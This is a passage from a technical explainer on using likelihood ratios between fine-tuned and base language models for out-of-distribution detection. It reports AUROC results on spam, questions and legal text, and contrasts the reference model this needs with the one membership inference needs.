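| Enron email | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
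| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The reversal in the first row occurs mainly because newsgroup posts are much longer than the film-review sentences and so need more bits in total. Reversing the likelihood ranking would already give an AUROC of 0.992 on this pair, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Likelihood per token would have been a fairer baseline. The results on voice commands and user requests are better evidence, because the familiar and unfamiliar texts are of the same general type.

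The ratio did worse than likelihood on SMS spam, and the larger 13-billion-parameter Llama model did worse still, with an AUROC of 0.810. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also predicts such text poorly, so subtracting the text's long code length makes the spam look familiar. Compressors cause the same error with complex unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning the reference model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but this requires examples of the OOD data.

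The ratio also does poorly on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on maths problems, it had an AUROC of 0.130 at detecting general yes-or-no questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer alone, which raised the AUROC to 0.614. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same change raised it from 0.387 to 0.888. Scoring the answer conditional on the question worked better for the maths model (0.751) but failed for the legal one (0.131).

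### What the subtraction must remove

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can also test whether a text was in the fine-tuning data, but the useful part of the difference is then the part specific to the training texts. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts. Its average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on held-out texts from the same source. About 84% of the improvement on the training texts therefore came from learning the domain, and only the remaining 0.062 was specific to those texts.

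For OOD detection, the 0.331 improvement is the signal, because text from an unrelated domain should show a much smaller one. A good reference removes what makes any text easy to predict and leaves the effect of learning the domain. For membership inference, that effect is noise, and it varies greatly from token to token. Chen and colleagues found that the largest improvements occurred on technical terms that appear in both members and non-members.

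The two tasks therefore need different references. An OOD detector needs a general reference that has not specialized in the familiar domain, while a membership test needs one that fits the domain as well as the tested model does but was not trained on the same examples. Duan and colleagues describe the reference for a membership test as a model trained on the same distribution but on largely separate data, and they note that such a model is hard to find when developers all collect their text from the same web. A compressor accounts for repetition and other simple patterns but not for a domain's vocabulary or subject matter, so it leaves most of the domain effect in the score.

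The membership signal can also contaminate an OOD test, as it did when Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with training images instead of held-out ones.
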